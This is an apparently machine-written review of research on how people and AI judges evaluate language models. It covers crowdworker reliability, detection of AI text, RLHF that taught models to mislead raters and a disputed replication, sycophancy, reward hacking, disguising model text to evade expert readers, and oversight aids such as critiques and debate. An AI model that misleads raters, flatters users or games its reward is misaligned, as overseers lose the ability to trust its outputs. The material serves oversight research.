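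The official rankings that Freitag and colleagues re-examined came from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation, where crowdworkers had placed a human translation from Chinese last of nine. The crowdworkers compared each translation with an English reference and did not see the Chinese, so their inexperience wasn't the only possible cause of the low ranking. The 2019 conference had produced claims of "super-human" translation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) notes that crowdworkers supplied about two-thirds of the 2019 judgements, and that only around half of those came from workers who had passed quality control.

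Inexperienced raters seem to err in the same direction. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a comparison across 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections. Because the crowdworkers share this bias, collecting more of their ratings can't remove it.

### Crowdworkers, teachers and repeated experiments

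Crowdworkers and experts also differ when they rate stories, which have no original text to check against. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for 200 story openings by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2. One set of crowdworkers saw only one kind of story. Another set saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. Three English teachers rated all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later.

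| Raters | Coherence, people | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, people | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowdworkers who saw only human stories or only GPT-2's barely distinguished the two in their ratings. Those who saw both side by side rated the human stories higher, by about two-thirds as much as the teachers did. Much of the apparent difference in skill between crowdworkers and teachers may therefore come from having something to compare with. The teachers could also compare, because they had read 200 human stories before reading GPT-2's. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

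Many crowdworkers were also rushing. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on a GPT-2 story, partly because they tried to work out what the author had meant.

The teachers barely agreed about coherence. Their alpha was 0.14 for human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, and crowdworkers reached 0.14 on human stories in one run. When two of the teachers re-rated 60 stories on which they had differed most, one of them changed their own score in about a fifth of cases. Even so, the teachers' average scores clearly separated the human stories from GPT-2's. Raters can disagree about individual texts and still get the overall comparison right, as the statistics of agreement predict.

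An evaluation is also of little use if repeating it gives a different result. Karpinska and colleagues ran the same rating task for the human stories on three different days, with the same entry requirements but new workers each time. The average relevance score was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Agreement between raters on grammar, measured by alpha, was 0.21, then −0.03, then 0.18. GPT-2's stories scored 3.44 for relevance, so a researcher who collected the human ratings on the third day would have concluded that the model was as good as people at following a prompt.

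The teachers' preference for human stories was more consistent. Karpinska and colleagues hired three more teachers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and these teachers also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports the same preference in a separate experiment with GPT-2 stories, and again when new teachers read the human and machine stories in random order. The teachers cost only a little more, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for the crowdworkers.

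Researchers often can't repeat a published evaluation because the paper leaves out details of the method. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to judge creative or open-ended text. Of these, 14 left out the number of raters, 32 the workers' qualifications, and 35 the workers' pay.

### How expectations change ratings

Outside experiments, people usually know which model they are using, and its reputation can affect their judgement. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this on 162 people. Each participant used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, a web page described the model either accurately or as a better or worse one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

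Before they started, participants with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those with an undersold model rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, both groups judged their model more accurately, and the gap between their ratings had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, and the description had no significant effect.

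Morabito and colleagues also asked what made people change their minds about a model. An increase of one standard deviation in how well the model had met people's expectations was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in their opinion of it. The quality of the finished work had no significant effect.

That last result is less secure than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average of three human raters, who agreed with each other just as weakly. Noise like this can hide a real link between quality and opinion. People who said a model had exceeded their expectations later rated it higher than they had at first, but this is unsurprising. There is better evidence that a description alone can shift ratings, and that an hour or so of use may not undo the shift.

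The paper also concludes that preference data on public leaderboards measures "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". The experiment can't establish that, because every participant saw a model's name and rated only that model. Hiding the names should remove most of the effect, as long as people can't recognise a model from its writing.

### Readers who recognise AI text

Some people recognise AI writing very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first asked five freelancers to identify the AI-written articles in a set of 60. Half came from American publications, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half on the same topics. The four freelancers who seldom used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles but mislabelled about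 52% of the human ones as AI-written, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, classified almost all the articles correctly.

The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well. Without training or feedback, the five experienced readers identified 93% of the AI texts in the first 60 articles on average and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones as AI. Across 300 articles written by people and three AI models, their majority vote was wrong once.

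These readers had learned the models' habits. They looked for words such as "crucial" and "testament", lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every expert sounds alike. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than current models. The inexperienced readers thought models make more, as did many of Clark and colleagues' readers four years earlier.

Knowledge of this kind can go out of date with a single model release. One of the five readers detected between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. The newer model used contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human writer. The researchers then gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the readers relied on and told it to avoid them. The same reader detected none of the resulting 30 articles, while the other four still detected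 between 87% and 100%.

The majority vote stayed accurate because only one of the five readers failed. If the weakest of the other four had failed too, a correct majority would have required all three remaining readers to be right, and the vote would have caught about 84% of the disguised articles. The experiment shows that readers this skilled exist, but five people chosen for their experience can't show how common they are among heavy chatbot users. The experiment also used models from 2024, so the scores may not hold for those of 2026.

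### What "indistinguishable" means

Clark and colleagues' finding about the average reader is solid, because they collected 1,950 verdicts in the GPT-3 test, enough to put average accuracy within about two percentage points of 50%. But a few very good readers would barely change the average. If one reader in 25 had been as accurate as the experienced group in Russell and colleagues' first test, and everyone else had guessed, the average would still have been below 52%. In 2021 hardly anyone had used a language model every day, so there may have been no such readers.

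A claim that model-written text is "indistinguishable" from human writing is incomplete unless it specifies who read the text, how much they read and what they had to do. Readers may be unable to identify a single sentence as machine-written but able to identify the document it comes from. One person with a minute to guess the author may also miss what ten people searching for errors would detect.

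Readers may also detect a difference that has no bearing on quality. Russell and colleagues found the name Emily or Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. A reader who knows this can identify many of those articles without learning whether they are good. *RoFT* treats a model as better when readers find its text harder to detect. By that standard, a developer could improve a model by varying the names, and perfect grammar would even count against the model.

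Text that passes as human can also be false. Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate, and their readers rarely used accuracy as a clue. Someone who is excellent at spotting AI prose may be no better than anyone else at judging whether an answer is correct.

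## Experiments on answers that raters cannot easily check

Researchers measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, by showing raters a model's answers to questions for which only the researchers have a trusted answer key. They make checking difficult by limiting raters' time, blocking internet access or recruiting people without the relevant training.

This rate can mislead on its own, because a rater who accepts every answer has a rate of 100% and one who rejects every answer has a rate of 0%. Approval is informative only if raters accept correct answers much more often than wrong ones. The rate also depends on conditions such as time. Raters with an hour would probably miss fewer errors than raters with three minutes, so a change in the rate within one experiment is more informative than the rate itself.

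### A model trained on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to notice. They compared two small models before and after RLHF, one on reading questions and one on programming. For each reading question, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers and argued for it. People working without a time limit had already established which answer was right. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

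For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on public votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, raters in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated less strongly with raters' verdicts (0.49).

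The raters were fairly skilled. For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

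| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

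Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain the extra errors. Error rates rose for most raters in all three cases (71%, 76% and 90%), not just for a few gullible people. The programming result is the weakest statistically because it comes from ten people and barely reaches the conventional threshold for significance.

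Raters' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers from the trained models. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent, and they supported wrong answers with selected quotations or invented statistics. The programming model wrote more tangled code after training, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading it, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

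Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled raters far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

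Under those conditions, the reading model could rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't detect whether its answers were correct. Training could therefore improve only how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the training that used public votes, but gave both models access to the full story. They also replaced Llama 2, an older Meta model that can't read long texts, with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

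Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they restored both faults and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. But "reward hacking", which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

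Wen's team stands by the experiment. They replied that popular training software often cuts texts short and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, though they accept that what counts as unintended deception is debatable. The point about busy raters is reasonable, but the raters in their study had the story. The published paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice. A developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it has no means of answering.

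The faults in the training code don't change the finding that raters accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after training, but it is in doubt whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so their 72% accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become easier or harder to detect. If those answers had become as convincing as in the original experiment, the false positive rate would have risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. Raters would then have accepted about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, down from 24 before training, because there were fewer wrong answers, but they would have caught a much smaller share of them.

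The critics also retrained a model for only one of the three cases. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's output, which may have encouraged dense programs. It is unknown how much this contributed. Chandna and colleagues still agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

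### Confidence, length and references

Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by something else, and may go by how confident it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and in either simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers and another scored overall quality. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

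Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language didn't significantly change how often crowdworkers reported errors.

The researchers were not neutral, since they knew what they were looking for. But that alone probably doesn't explain why they and the crowdworkers disagreed about whether cautious answers had more or fewer errors.

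Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though neither depends on the prompt. This suggests that raters' first impression of an answer affects how they judge its details.

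In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing to respond lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it surprisingly little. A developer who trains on such scores therefore has a stronger incentive to reduce refusals than to reduce factual errors.

A consistent explanation can affect people much as an assertive tone does. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a model called Theta. When its explanation was consistent, they were more confident in their own answers but no more accurate. They were also less confident when Theta was right than when it was wrong, perhaps because the correct answers to some questions were counterintuitive.

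Length and references can also reassure a rater. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tended to give good scores to long answers with many references, even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or broken. When a fluent answer contained a gap or contradiction, they often repaired it themselves and treated the model's speculation as useful detail. One prompt asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini answered that the charter did not exist but listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

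This study describes in detail how gap-filling happens, but it is weak evidence of how common gap-filling is, because all three evaluators belonged to the research team and the questions and scoring forms changed from round to round. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent. This is a plausible interpretation, but they didn't vary fluency separately or measure a false positive rate.

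### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped, though no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

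They then ran an experiment with known answers, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, they prepared two replies to a user who believed it. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed as persuasively as possible. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions (those that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, had rated more likely to be true).

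Explaining the correction may matter a great deal. The preference model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on human choices, scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model scored the sycophantic reply higher only 45% of the time, even for the hardest misconceptions.

The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them, not whether people like to hear that they are right. The sycophantic replies were also unusually strong. Sharma and colleagues had instructed a model to write them, and kept whichever of 4,096 attempts a preference model scored highest. Ordinary chatbot answers would probably persuade fewer people.

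In the most recent analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. Agreeing with a user is often correct, so they used a language model to grade both how far each answer supported the user's claims and whether those claims deserved support. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to three sets of human choices: the Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects preferences from people in five countries.

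| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these differences weak and note that they are often largest where the user was right. This is evidence against the simple explanation that raters reward flattery. But the many ties make the preference look smaller than it is. When one answer in a pair was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. A shared bias of that size can reverse the ranking of closely matched models.

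The datasets disagree about cases where the user is wrong, which is where the risk lies. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the Anthropic raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters leaned against it by 2.3. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain. The more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison can't show that agreement caused the preference. Even so, the contrast suggests that sycophancy in human ratings depends heavily on who the raters are and what their task is. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, while the Anthropic crowdworkers only imagined being the user.

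### Hard questions and easy checks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that people are not suspicious enough of models' answers to hard questions to protect themselves from wrong answers. Participants labelled models' answers to questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and the reformatting of text as correct, incorrect or not really an answer, or said they were unsure. In a separate study, people had estimated how hard the questions were.

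People could tell which questions were hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them. They also accepted wrong answers to easy questions. The only tasks on which they rarely did so were easy sums and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where answers are simple to check. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" takes some thought, but anyone can confirm in seconds that "quoting" uses the same letters. Raters are therefore protected when an answer is easy to check, even if the question was hard to solve.

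Zhou and colleagues also compared successive models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project. Early models often gave responses that plainly did not answer the question. Later models, especially those trained with human feedback, almost always answered. They gave more correct answers, but many of their answers were plausible and wrong, so a growing share of their failures were the kind that people miss.

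The participants were mostly non-experts, and the newest model tested was GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models with tools or more sophisticated reasoning might behave differently.

### Experiments with newer models

Seeing a reasoning model's lengthy reasoning might help raters check its answer, or might merely reassure them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Participants who had finished high school judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups of 25 people saw different explanations with the answers.

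| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Without an explanation, participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Showing them the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, near one half, so approval became a better indicator that an answer was correct. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support this for the full reasoning.

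The groups were also too small to rank the explanations. Each figure in the last column comes from about 100 judgements, so two figures would have to differ by about 14 points to pass a conventional significance test, but the largest difference is 11.

Participants' feeling that they had understood an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their verdicts were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their verdicts were right.

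People may have some ability to spot a language model's wrong answers and still not improve on its accuracy. Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) saw a model's guess before giving their own answer. They moved towards the guess less strongly when it was wrong, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone. Those who saw the guess without supporting arguments were 69% accurate, significantly less than the model alone.

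Experts also miss many errors in AI outputs. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors in which the assessment reported something that wasn't there and 40% of those in which it left something out. The detection rate for the system's natural mistakes could be higher or lower.

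Raters now also have to judge agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. A rater must establish what the agent did, which may differ from what it reports in its final message. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that researchers re-examined 30 agent runs that human annotators had labelled successful and judged that eight had failed. They call this a false positive rate of 27%, but that term normally means the share of failed runs that annotators accepted, which can't be calculated from these results. With only 30 runs, the true share of accepted runs that failed could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 46%, and some of the disagreement may come from stricter rules about what counts as success.

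None of these experiments measured how often raters accept wrong answers from the leading models of late 2026. Those models make fewer mistakes on questions like the ones above, so a new experiment would need harder questions or many more answers to collect enough errors to measure this rate.

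## Experiments that give raters help

Raters who can't check an answer alone may be able to do so with help from another language model, or even the one that wrote it. But that model may also be wrong, and persuasive. Researchers have let people question a model in conversation, shown them written criticism of an answer, and had two debaters argue for them. Others have replaced the human rater with a model.

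### Sandwiching

To test whether such help works, researchers need a way to tell which answers are right when the raters can't. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people. For example, a chatbot may know more medicine than the general public but less than doctors. Members of the public try to get sound medical advice from it without consulting doctors, and doctors then judge how well they did. If a method works in many subjects and for groups with different amounts of knowledge, Cotra sees no particular reason for it to fail once a model becomes slightly better than the best experts.

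One commenter on the post was less hopeful. Business owners who know no law have worked with lawyers for centuries, yet the commenter expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version with an Anthropic chatbot. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Another answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it.

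| Who answered | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than the chatbot alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. For the stories, they asked it for quotations and looked them up in the text. For MMLU, they asked it whether each option was true or false, in a new conversation each time, so that contradictions would show. One participant first asked for facts and definitions, to avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

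Help made people more confident as well as more accurate. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so slight underconfidence became slight overconfidence. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but about 16 of those answers (19%) were wrong. On the stories, where people could check quotations, average confidence (75%) stayed close to accuracy (77%).

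The experiment had only five people per task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for scoring too high without help (84% and 89%). Sandwiching requires raters who know less than the model, so the exclusion makes sense, but it also removed the people whom a weaker chatbot was most likely to mislead. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the chatbot. They barely improved between the first and second half of the task, so this probably had little effect.

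In the later *Confirmation bias* experiment (2025), people who saw a model's guess were no more accurate than the model alone. They received a finished guess, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants could question the chatbot before it gave a final answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which human–AI teams did worse if the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem.

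### Written critiques

Confirming a mistake that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. For this reason, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to criticise summaries as well as write them, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked raters to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some raters worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, some of which contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

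Raters with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted raters', so the assisted raters weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. But they made more criticisms, and judging by the published figures, the number of mistaken ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

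Help also made raters harsher. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries with help, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. It is unclear how much of the extra criticism was deserved, because these summaries had no planted flaws to check against. A critic that made raters mark everything down equally would expose more flaws without helping them tell good summaries from bad ones. To rule this out, researchers would need to count how often raters with help marked down summaries known to be sound.

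A critic can help only with the flaws it describes. When Saunders and colleagues asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a summary was flawed, its answers suggested that it could detect problems it didn't mention in its criticisms. The gap between what the models could detect and what they described showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. But larger models did write more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise.

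McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of OpenAI's GPT-4, mainly on errors that people had planted:

1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described it.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rated several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each one mentioned the bug, invented other bugs or complained about trivia.
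4. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic through RLHF.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code themselves. They typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

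Neither comparison covers the errors that matter most for reliability, which are those that models make naturally and people overlook. One used bugs that people had planted, and the other used errors that an earlier rater had already caught. However, CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", and most of that data was unrelated to code.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how many problems it raised, but longer critiques listed more false bugs as well as more real ones. Contractors given CriticGPT's critique as a draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, reported fewer false ones, and wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone.

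Contractors in these teams often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering the critique. Filtering works only while people can tell real bugs from invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to do this when a critique makes obscure claims.

### Debate

When a critic helps a rater, nobody rebuts the critic's mistakes. In a debate, two experts defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Debate is also a demanding test for the judge, because the expert defending the wrong answer has an incentive to find the most convincing evidence for it.

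Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. The debaters had the story and could reveal short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they instead heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

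In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debates between language models help people answer questions about stories they haven't read, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who saw a debate reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, partly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. Judges then identified the truth more accurately.

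Debate easily beats a baseline of people who have heard nothing about the story, because even a poor debate passes on some information. The single expert is a more useful baseline, since hearing from one expert resembles taking advice from a chatbot that may be wrong. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by ten percentage points over the single expert.

In both experiments, the debaters' main advantage was access to a text the judge couldn't see, and one genuine quotation could settle the question. McAleese and colleagues call this a "toy setting". A judge of a mathematical proof or a computer program can usually see all of it but may lack the skill to follow it, and a quotation won't help with that.

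The 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when nothing is hidden from raters. The share of correct verdicts rose from 53% to about 60% when raters saw arguments for and against an answer, but it did the same when they saw the model's full reasoning, and the groups were small enough for the difference to be chance. The experiment is only a weak test of debate, because the arguments were explanations shown beside an answer, without debaters who could reply to each other.

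### Replacing the rater with a model

If models catch more bugs than the people they assist, an evaluator might use a model as the judge instead of people. This is now common, and Arena publishes automatic scores for new models while human votes accumulate. But LLM judges have their own biases. In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) describes Google's guidance on auditing them. Google warns that they may favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and change their verdict when the answers appear in a different order. They may also give higher scores to related models.

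Like LLM judges, human raters tend to favor long, polished answers, but only a model can be asked to judge its own writing without knowing it. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, a 70% increase would mean that the model chose it in 68. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because people may have undervalued some good answers.

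*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by using questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, with each pair shown in both orders. The models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, and preferred their own answers more often. When Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, preferred its own answer to a maths problem that only one of the two models got right, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

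However, when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true. Suppose Qwen is right in 96 of 100 pairs where only one answer is right. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four, 96 of those 99 choices are correct, or 97%. A judge that always chose Qwen's answer without reading either one would be right 96% of the time. The 97% therefore reflects Qwen's skill at maths much more than its skill at judging.

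This is a serious weakness in a judge, because an evaluator most needs a judge where its own answer would be wrong. It is also consistent with the theorem on judging stronger models, which shows a limit on how many expert labels a judge can save when it makes at least as many errors as the model it judges. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length before judging. They tested older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

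Expert ratings also suggest that quality only partly explains why LLM judges prefer their own outputs. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine LLM judges with human experts on more than 5,000 outputs, using a statistical method to separate bias from differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, and some judges also favoured other models from the same family.

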